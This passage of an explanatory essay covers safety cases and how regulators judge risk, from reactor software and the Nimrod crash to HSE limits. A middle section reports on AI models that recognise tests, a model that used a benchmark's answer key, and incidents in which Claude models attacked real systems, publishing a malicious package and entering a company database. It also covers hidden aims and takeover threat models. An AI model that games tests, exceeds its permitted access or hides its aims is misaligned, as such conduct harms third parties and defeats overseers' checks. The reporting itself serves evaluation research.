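| Certificate that the developers followed company procedures | 95% | 80% | 0.09 |
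| 5,000 simulated accidents, all handled correctly | 99% | 30% | 0.53 |
| 5,000 more of the same kind, all handled correctly | 99% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Code analysis finds no input that prevents a shutdown | 90% | 3% | 0.94 |

If she starts with even odds, the first three items bring her confidence to 81 percent, and the code analysis raises it to 99 percent. The second set of simulations adds very little, because a program that passed the first set would probably pass the second whether or not it had a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that new evidence is most useful when, given the evidence so far, it would be surprising if the claim were false.

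Rushby concedes that credible figures are hard to get and that reviewers will usually rely on judgement. The exercise still helps, because filling in the third column requires a reviewer to imagine what evidence a faulty system would have produced.

Reviewers also have to separate measurements from what the developers infer from them. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. Planes that came back from missions had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. It would have been a mistake to infer that the fuselage needed more armour, because the figures left out the planes that were lost. Abraham Wald recognised that planes hit in the engines had mostly not returned, and advised armouring the engines. In the shutdown case, the measurement is that the program handled 5,000 simulated accidents. To infer that it will handle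 a real one, the developers need a further claim, that real sensor readings will resemble the simulated ones.

### Searching for defeaters

The assessor now looks for defeaters, the claims that would remove the justification for a belief. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim, an *undercutting* defeater denies that the claim follows from its support, and an *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the support itself. She and her colleagues record each one with its outcome:

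| Possible defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The program ignored a reading of 95°C in a trial last year (rebutting) | Refuted: technicians had unplugged the program |
| Real sensor readings are noisier than simulated ones (undercutting) | Upheld: the developers repeat the simulations with recorded noise |
| The tested program is not the installed one (undermining) | Refuted: the two files are identical |
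| All three sensors come from one batch and could share a fault (undercutting) | Upheld: the developers fit sensors from three different makers |
| Two sensors could be out of action at the same moment (rebutting) | Accepted as a remaining doubt |

Each sensor is out of action for one hour in 10,000, so if their failures are independent, the chance that at least two are out of action at once is about 3 in 100 million. The assessor accepts that doubt because the chance is so small, but writes it down.

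Until someone answers a defeater, the claim it challenges is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it. Those claims may still be true. If the developers had tested the wrong program, the reactor might still shut down correctly, but nobody would have good reason to think so. Refuted defeaters stay in the record so that later reviewers don't have to raise them again.

Rushby distinguishes the incompleteness of testing from mistakes like testing the wrong program. No set of tests covers everything, but developers can run more tests or add a code analysis that covers every input for a narrower range of faults. If they tested the wrong program, the results are worthless, and running more tests on that program won't help.

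Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to keep some remaining doubts if each poses only a small risk, judged by how likely it is and the worst that could follow. But the doubts can add up. For example, when an automatic checker can't decide whether some lines of code are safe, people must check them by hand and may make mistakes. Ten such lines might be acceptable, but a hundred might not.

### When a case is finished

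Rushby considers a safety case finished when its logic is valid, the evidence for each claim is strong enough, and neither the developers nor the reviewers can think of any new information that would change the verdict. He lets developers of less critical systems use weaker evidence but not weaker logic. The aviation software standard DO-178C also requires less for less critical software, with 71 objectives at the most critical of its four main levels and 26 at the least critical.

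The information that would change the verdict may be something no reviewer has imagined. Rushby addresses this problem by requiring evidence for any claim that a list is complete, such as the claim that the reactor has only six kinds of accident to fear. Developers who claim to have listed every condition give reviewers a specific claim to challenge, whereas those who write "this holds, but there may be other conditions" leave the gap for someone else to find. Stating the claim exposes the doubt but doesn't reduce it. The evidence that a list is complete will often be the weakest in the case, because developers seldom learn how many hazards a method has missed until accidents reveal them.

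Critics also worry that developers might fill a case with answers to far-fetched objections, and that a hostile reviewer could keep inventing new ones. Rushby replies that managers should screen objections for relevance, and that the criterion makes objections easier to dismiss as the case matures, because the record will already contain answers to most of them. This works well against repeated objections, but a new one still takes time to investigate. As with any other evidence, the assessor has to judge whether the answer could change the decision enough to justify that time.

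### The four perspectives of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have built the criterion into a method called Assurance 2.0, which examines a case from four perspectives:

- *Logical.* Do the subclaims guarantee the claims above them, and is the evidence for each strong enough?
- *Probabilistic.* How confident should reviewers be in the main claim, and which parts of the argument are weakest?
- *Dialectical.* What defeaters can people find, and has somebody answered each one?
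- *Residual risk.* How much harm could the accepted doubts do, separately and together?

The logical check matters most. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call their own methods for calculating confidence "fairly weak" and use them mainly to decide how much effort a given level of risk warrants.

Developers can also build the whole case out of defeaters. In *eliminative argumentation*, they start from the claim that the system is unsafe, list every reason why it might be, and refute each one. Francis Bacon proposed the idea in 1620 as a way to establish scientific theories, by refuting all the reasons why they might be false. Engineers have used the method for the system that protects the LHC's own equipment. It makes developers think about failure from the start, but it depends as heavily as any other method on a complete list. If they overlook one way for the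 reactor's rods to jam, refuting the others doesn't show that the rods won't jam that way.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

A regulator might want one figure for her confidence in the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby used to suggest multiplying the confidence in each piece of evidence or, more cautiously, adding up the doubts. If a case had 50 pieces of evidence and reviewers were 99 percent confident in each, the first method would give 61 percent confidence in the main claim and the second would give 50 percent. Both figures would rise if the developers deleted some of the evidence. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these methods for general use.

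Other researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway set out to test 12 of them by taking each proposal's own worked example and changing the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. Nine of the 12 gave an answer that didn't make sense in at least one case. Two of the others had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third's example didn't allow a fair test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore overstate the result when they write that all 12 can give implausible answers.

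One method scored the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. With good evidence about every hazard, the score was 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked it. They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

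In another method, raising the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent raised the confidence that the system was safe only from 86.4 percent to 90.0 percent. A third method used a questionnaire about the people who had compiled a list of hazards. One question was whether there was information on their competence, so two engineers with a long, documented record of incompetence could earn a high score.

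Few of the proposals came with evidence from real users. The evidence for one came from an experiment with 31 master's students. For another, it came from a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a new method that depends on why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims support the claim in different ways, confidence can rise as they are combined. If each covers a separate part of the problem, the method can average the confidence in each, then multiply the result by the confidence that the list of subclaims is complete. In the second example, 85 percent confidence in the list would give 76.5 percent confidence in safety, while 0.1 percent confidence in the list would give less than 0.1 percent confidence in safety.

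Averaging can still hide one bad hazard among 21. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would already have rejected such a case when they checked its logic. This is reasonable, but it relies on people to catch the dangerous error that the calculation can hide. Graydon and Holloway also proposed tests that go beyond avoiding absurd answers: different analysts should get similar figures for the same case, and systems with higher figures should have fewer accidents.

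An assessor who needs a figure to predict how long a system will run without failing can look at how systems approved in the same way have performed. Rushby notes that, as of 2020, no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure blamed on software approved to the strictest aviation level. As far as he knew, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were no exception, because the software had met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. Software can therefore have a good record even when the aircraft using it do not.

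### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident for the British government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises his account of the accident. Fuel probably overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed, and earlier incidents should have served as warnings.

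BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to passages of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), it cost more than £400,000, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than they thought, because the flaws introduced in 1979 and 1989 had not been there for all of that time. The assumption also removed the reason to look hard for hazards. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Haddon-Cave concluded the work had become a "paperwork" exercise and stressed that safety cases are for managing risk, not assuming safety.

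In his summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he described this safety case as the best opportunity to find flaws that had lain hidden for years. He didn't conclude that safety cases are useless. He said that if the people preparing this one had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost. An assessor looking for what would defeat the case needed to ask how fuel could reach a hot pipe.

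### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticises safety cases mainly because the task itself invites confirmation bias. She argues that people who have to make the case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She has also suggested that regulators who read such a case adopt the way its writers think when they should be challenging it.

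Some of her critics doubt that confirmation bias is unique to safety cases. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the complaint that developers write safety cases only after finishing the design, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

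Rushby's remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters. Weighing the evidence also helps, because reviewers must consider what they would expect to see if the system were unsafe. These measures should reduce confirmation bias, but *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that eliminating it is extremely difficult or even impossible. Developers who list defeaters to their own case may choose the ones they can easily answer. A regulator could test how well her reviewers search by giving them a case with a serious flaw planted in it.

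### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

People have cited offshore oil both for and against safety cases. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have stopped since regulators began requiring safety cases there. Leveson wrote that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates" than others. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement.

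Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. Equipment, training and inspection may all have changed in the North Sea when the rules did. Offshore drilling may be more dangerous than other work no matter how companies manage it, and regulators may have required safety cases because of that danger.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published papers, few of them systematic, and on interviews about people's own experience. Better research is difficult because companies keep their safety cases confidential and won't pay to assure the same system twice. Serious accidents are also too rare to show a difference quickly. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so they would rather ask whether a safety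 case does more good than spending the same money on something else, such as following a detailed technical standard.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first compare how well engineers understood the hazards under each approach, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar wheel-braking system but would reduce safety events for a pilotless aircraft that taxis by itself. They doubt that industry would pay for such a study.

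## Assessing AI systems whose tests may not match their use

The developers of the reactor's shutdown program could assume it would respond to readings in a real accident as it did to the same readings in a simulation. Developers of AI models cannot assume this, because a model may detect signs of a test and act differently. They may also be unable to repeat a test because the model has since been updated or withdrawn.

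### Whether models recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined how common evaluation awareness is among 37 models with publicly downloadable *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The models judged whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or from ordinary use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 71 percent, compared with 82 percent for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions added 5 to 17 points to its score, and making it ten times larger added about 7.

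Much of the models' skill at telling tests from ordinary use came from recognising the format of test questions. In another experiment, some ordinary prompts looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 62 percent, and one model dropped from 68 percent to 51. But disguising a test may not remove the information inside the model that distinguishes it from ordinary use. When the team reworded a set of questions, the same model's accuracy at telling test prompts from ordinary ones fell from 58 to 34 percent, yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could still separate them almost perfectly.

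A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an assessor only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18 percent on average. Compliance fell to 12 percent when the models were told the situation was real, and to 13 percent when they were told a grader would assess the answer. Nayan and colleagues call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds" on safety, but these averages don't show that, since both statements made the models more cautious. Real users seldom say that their situation is real, so that statement may have looked like part of a test. Calling a request hypothetical, by contrast, raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

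The team also compared six measures of evaluation awareness and related behaviour. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at spotting tests changed their answers less when the framing changed. A single score for evaluation awareness is therefore a poor guide to how a model's behaviour will change in use. The largest models in the study had 32 billion weights, so the figures may not apply to the most capable commercial models.

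### Which claims survive a gap between tests and use

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has looked for internal signs that its models recognise tests. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, report that it found them in 26 percent of the problems in a software benchmark, 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 percent of real conversations. Such a sign does not show that the model would otherwise have acted differently. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions with how often it occurs in conditions like real use:

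$$\text{Evaluation Differential} = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{use}}$$

An overall average cannot show how much a model's behavior differs between test-like trials and other trials. Suppose a developer runs equal numbers of each. One model behaves safely in every test-like trial and in none of the others, while a second behaves safely in half the trials of each kind. Both average 50 percent, but the difference between the two kinds of trial is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

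Vishwarupe and colleagues work out what remains of a safety claim when there is a gap, or when nobody has measured it:

| Kind of claim | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can find this kind of software flaw | The claim, for the tested conditions, but not how often it will happen in use |
| Upper bound | The model does harm no more often in use than in the test | The claim, if there is evidence that the test makes harm more likely |
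| Frequency | The model gives harmful answers 2 percent of the time in use | A weaker claim, such as a range or a limit in one direction |
| Threshold | The model deceives users less than 10 percent of the time | Only a claim about the test, if the gap could take the rate in use past the threshold |
| Any claim with an unmeasured gap | | A weakened claim, until somebody measures the gap |

Suppose a model deceives people in 5 percent of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 percent. If the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, it is 25 percent and the claim is false. Claims about behaviour that a model could hold back during a test, such as deception or hiding an ability, are the most likely to fail in this way. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, trained models to take fewer covert actions. The training reduced covert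 actions in tests but also made the models more aware of being tested. When researchers suppressed that awareness, covert actions became more common again, so at least part of the improvement depended on the models' awareness of being tested.

A model that recognises a test can also change what the test measures. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, then found the answer key and used it. Its score still shows what it achieved under those conditions, but not how well it would research a question without an answer key.

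Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit in which evaluators write a version of each task that resembles real use, and ask people who don't know which version is which to tell them apart. The evaluators then run the same model on both versions and remove suspected clues one at a time to see which ones matter. However, people may miss clues that a model notices. A developer who chooses what counts as real use can also influence the result, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge that choice. They apply the method only to published reports and make no new measurements.

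### When models treated the real internet as a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer and was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

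In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

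Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent of it that way. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, the same as without those signs. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a line explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet.

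Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further signs that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut how often the model acted against the company from 69 to 23 percent. An evaluator who asked only whether the model thought it was in a simulation would have missed the more important belief, that the real company was part of the exercise.

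Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The runs therefore cannot show what these two models would do if they believed the situation was real. The rates are also probably too high, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

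The runs are still useful evidence, because a model that does harm when it believes nothing is real can do real harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 40 percent of the exercises it believes are simulated and in none that it believes are real. If it mistakes a real system for a simulated one 1 time in 50, it will harm a real system about once in 125 encounters.

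These incidents suggest that a model can behave worse when it classifies its situation as a test, whereas the usual worry is that it will behave better. Nayan and colleagues found the same in a much smaller model. It complied with harmful requests more often when they shifted its internal activity towards the pattern for "evaluation", and less often when they shifted it towards "deployment". An assessor should therefore not assume that a test makes a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

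Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misconduct this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within the rules. Tests that leave out such a situation would miss the problem even if the model could not recognise a test.

### Repeating a test after the model has changed

An organisation that builds a product on another company's AI model may not know which version of the model it is using, whereas an airline knows which software version its flight computers run. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) points out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the organisation cannot freeze the configuration it assessed. A test passed in March may therefore have been run on a different version from the one in use in June.

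Developers also withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists lost access for ongoing and comparative studies as one downside. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each model, such as November 9, 2027, for Claude Fable 5.2, so an assessor can plan to repeat any tests before then.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025 that these commitments went beyond anything seen at other AI laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process.

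Stored weights are useful to an outside assessor only if the company lets her run them. The promise also does not clearly cover early versions of a model, and one of the four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed that incident. The company found it in August only because it had kept the transcript, and it could still query that version of the model.

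### Steps for an assessor

An assessor can allow for both obstacles in the following way:

1. *State which version and setting the claim covers.* "Claude refuses dangerous requests" is too vague. The claim should name the model version, its instructions and tools, the intended users and the dates of the tests. It should lapse if any of these changes in a way that could affect the result.
2. *Ask what the result would have been had the model known it was a test.* She can run the same tasks with clues added and then removed. If the results don't change, the clues may have been too weak. Mythos 5 carried on despite realistic security certificates but mostly stood down after a plain statement, so she should try clues of different strengths. She should also ask what the model would have done if it had been sure that the situation was real.
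3. *Seek evidence that does not rest on behaviour alone.* Tools that interpret a model's internal activity weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was less sure of the simulation than it claimed. Anthropic warns that such tools can make things up, so she should check whether their readings predict what the model does. Training records can show what the developers rewarded.
4. *Keep what a repeat needs.* This includes the weights or a promise of access to them, the exact prompts, the tools, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and complete transcripts. Other people can then score the answers again. When Nayan and colleagues scored answers by keywords, 1 of 140 framing effects was significant, but when an AI model judged them, 21 were.

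### Safety cases for AI models

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers of the most capable models write a safety case before major decisions such as a release. In their illustration, the developer has to show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer lists the dangerous abilities the model would need, sets a limit for each, and tests whether the model stays below those limits. The case allows for some improvement after release, but the developer has to write a new one if the model improves beyond that.

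No feasible number of tests could directly support a figure of 1 in 10 million, so the case depends on whether the list of abilities is complete and the limits are low enough. The case also fails once a model has those abilities. After the incidents of 2026, for example, a developer could hardly argue that its best models cannot break into computers. It would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably.

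*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this work from the viewpoint of safety engineering. It says AI developers treat a model as safe to release because they have tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one of many steps. A safety case that begins at release risks becoming "paper safety", as the Nimrod's did. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start it before training, log each hazard and what they did about it, and make somebody responsible for accepting the remaining risk. To keep a model from helping people make weapons, for instance, a developer could change the model's training data, train it to refuse, add safeguards for requests that still succeed, and record what those safeguards might miss.

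The history of Mythos 5 supports keeping hazard logs. Anthropic trained one version of the model with exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, such as stopping when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible, and another version without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in tests of its conduct, but the difference was within the usual variation and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. A hazard log would have recorded that the company had removed a precaution and why, although it would not have proved at the time that this was a mistake.

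Engineers, however, can predict how a change to an engine will affect it much better than AI developers can predict the effect of a change in training. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an engine.

Some AI safety researchers think that companies are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for systems that surpass human experts, especially if such systems arrive within a few years. A company would have to protect the model's weights from theft by the most capable governments. It would also have to rule out that the model was hiding aims of its own. Behavioural tests are weak evidence about this, because an honest model and a deceptive one might both pass. Suppose earlier evidence has brought the chance of hidden aims down to 3 percent,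 and the company's limit is 0.25 percent. The company would still need further evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the model has no hidden aims as if it does.

The same researchers expect that most companies would go ahead without a convincing safety case, because a long pause would let competitors overtake them. A breakthrough in interpreting models' internal activity could prove these forecasts wrong. Even if the forecasts are right, a company that tries and fails to write a safety case may learn where the largest risks are.

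### Whether anyone can rehearse the first critical use

The problem may be harder still for an AI system powerful enough to take control away from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that developers have to get such a system right on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody alive to correct it. He accepted that they can learn from weaker systems beforehand. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compared the situation to France's reliance on the Maginot Line fortifications in 1940. Once they had failed, the country fell and could not try again.

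Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first time that an AI system, or a group of them, could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, the systems are able to do the harm, so safety depends on what they choose to do. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to keep any single system from reaching that position, but that this would be harder with a group of systems that can coordinate.

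A failure that nobody could learn from is not alarming in itself if it is very unlikely. Someone killed by poisoned bottled water could not learn from the mistake, but a new bottle of water is almost certainly not poisoned. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in similar situations where less is at stake, as they did before the Moon landing.

Two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, think the argument undervalues such practice. Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from trial and error, and says Yudkowsky often confuses having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything before it. Marks adds that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to practise. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question is whether developers will learn *enough*. Both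 sides agree that developers can learn something from weaker systems, but disagree about how much of that will still apply to a far more powerful one.

The incidents at Anthropic give each side some support. The models did not hide what they were doing, so the company could study their misconduct and add tests for it, which is the kind of practice Marks has in mind. But Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the problem, and its re-enactments could not show what newer models would do if they believed the situation was real. A system able to take control would be in a position no earlier system had been in, and it might recognise this.

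Developers can at least measure how well tests have predicted behavior in use so far. Before each release, they could write down how they expect the model to behave in use, based on its tests, and later compare this with what happened. A record of accurate predictions would be a reason to trust the next one about a model of similar power, but much weaker evidence about the first system that people could not stop.

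## Deciding while a claim stays open, and reopening it later

An AI company that cannot show whether its new model is safe still has to release it or hold it back. Holding it back to look for more evidence is also a choice, and it has drawbacks. Once another test is not worth running, or nobody can run one, somebody has to decide while the question is still open. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision.

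### Burden and standard of proof

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a fire has destroyed the factory records for the explosive bolts. With the same evidence, the capsule stays on the ground if the manufacturer has to show that the bolts will fire, but flies if a critic has to show that they won't.

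Courts set different standards for different kinds of case. In most civil cases, a claimant wins if her claim is more likely to be true than false, whereas a criminal court convicts only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. Judges avoid turning that phrase into a percentage, but the reasoning behind inductive risk suggests one. If convicting an innocent person is $k$ times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and $p$ is the probability of guilt, convicting does less expected harm only when

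$$k(1-p) < p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 91 percent. If starting an unsafe reactor would do 10,000 times as much harm as leaving a safe one idle, the operator should be 99.99 percent sure the reactor is safe before starting it.

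When the standard is that high and there is little evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, who has the design, the records and the means to run tests. But critics could then block any project by raising doubts that take far longer to answer than to state. A regulator can divide the burden by asking critics to describe a plausible way for the harm to happen, and then asking the developer to show that the risk is low enough.

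### Official limits on tolerable risk

"Low enough" needs a definition. HSE treats some risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and others as so small that inspectors will not usually press for more. Risks between the two are tolerable if whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. For the risk of death, it suggests these boundaries:

| Risk | Boundary |
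|---|---|
| Unacceptable for a worker | Above 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Unacceptable for a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Broadly acceptable for anyone | Below 1 in a million per year |
| Unacceptable for an industrial site, for accidents that kill 50 or more people | Above 1 in 5,000 per year |

These figures are based on risks that people have put up with. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was roughly the risk that miners, quarry workers, demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already ran. The figure for large accidents comes from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those plants to be just tolerable after improvements. The risk in most industries is far below the limits. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

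The duty to go below the limits therefore matters more in practice. It comes from a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner must prove the disproportion. HSE adds that a company cannot justify leaving out a measure by saying it can't afford it.

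Suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by a machine each year, and a guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the guard's benefit is worth about £100,000. A guard that cost £150,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would probably have to fit it anyway, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE has no formula for how large the disproportion must be, but expects it to be larger when the risk is higher.

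*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, argues that this duty has come to tighten safety requirements without ever loosening them. In one case, the designers of a reactor added expensive air filters that reduced radiation doses by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. The nuclear regulator also converts the "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million into a dose of radiation. It assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose (the *linear no-threshold model*). At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, one in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, a quarter of what a passenger receives on one transatlantic flight. Officially, inspectors use this figure only to decide when to stop pressing for improvements, but the taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as a target.

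The taskforce wants the law to require precautions proportionate to the risk, without the bias towards safety that "gross disproportion" implies. This position has some judicial support. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* cites *Quantum v Baker*, a Supreme Court case in which a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. But a bias towards safety makes up for errors in estimating the risk, and those errors are likely to be largest for rare disasters.

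In March 2026, the UK government told Parliament that an independent panel would review how people interpret the limits for nuclear power. The panel's deadline was June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that official definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

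The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in July 2026, when it proposed dropping its rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" and relying on fixed limits. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the commission's reason was that nobody could tell how far below the limits was far enough. With a fixed limit, an operator knows when she can stop reducing doses, but she can also ignore a cheap improvement once she is under the limit.

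### Precaution, and Sunstein's objection

All these limits require an estimate of the risk. When there is no credible estimate, HSE uses the *precautionary principle*. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's wording, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. HSE applies the principle only if there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur. A critic can supply that reason by showing that the activity resembles something known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical account of how the harm would occur. HSE then assumes a credible bad case. For instance, it might assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control exposure accordingly.

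Some versions are much stricter and would forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a principle this strong forbids everything, because doing nothing also creates risks. It would forbid building a new reactor because there might be an accident, but it would also forbid leaving the reactor unbuilt because the country might then burn more gas, which damages health and the climate. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the rest. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

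A defender could answer that the risks on each side are seldom alike. If a mistake in one direction would be permanent and a mistake in the other would cause a year's delay, caution clearly favours the delay. That is a good answer, but it depends on comparing the risks on both sides, which is what Sunstein asks regulators to do. He does not object to the Rio wording, and would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to warn the public, and even stronger evidence a legal restriction.

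### How a court can judge a risk it cannot calculate

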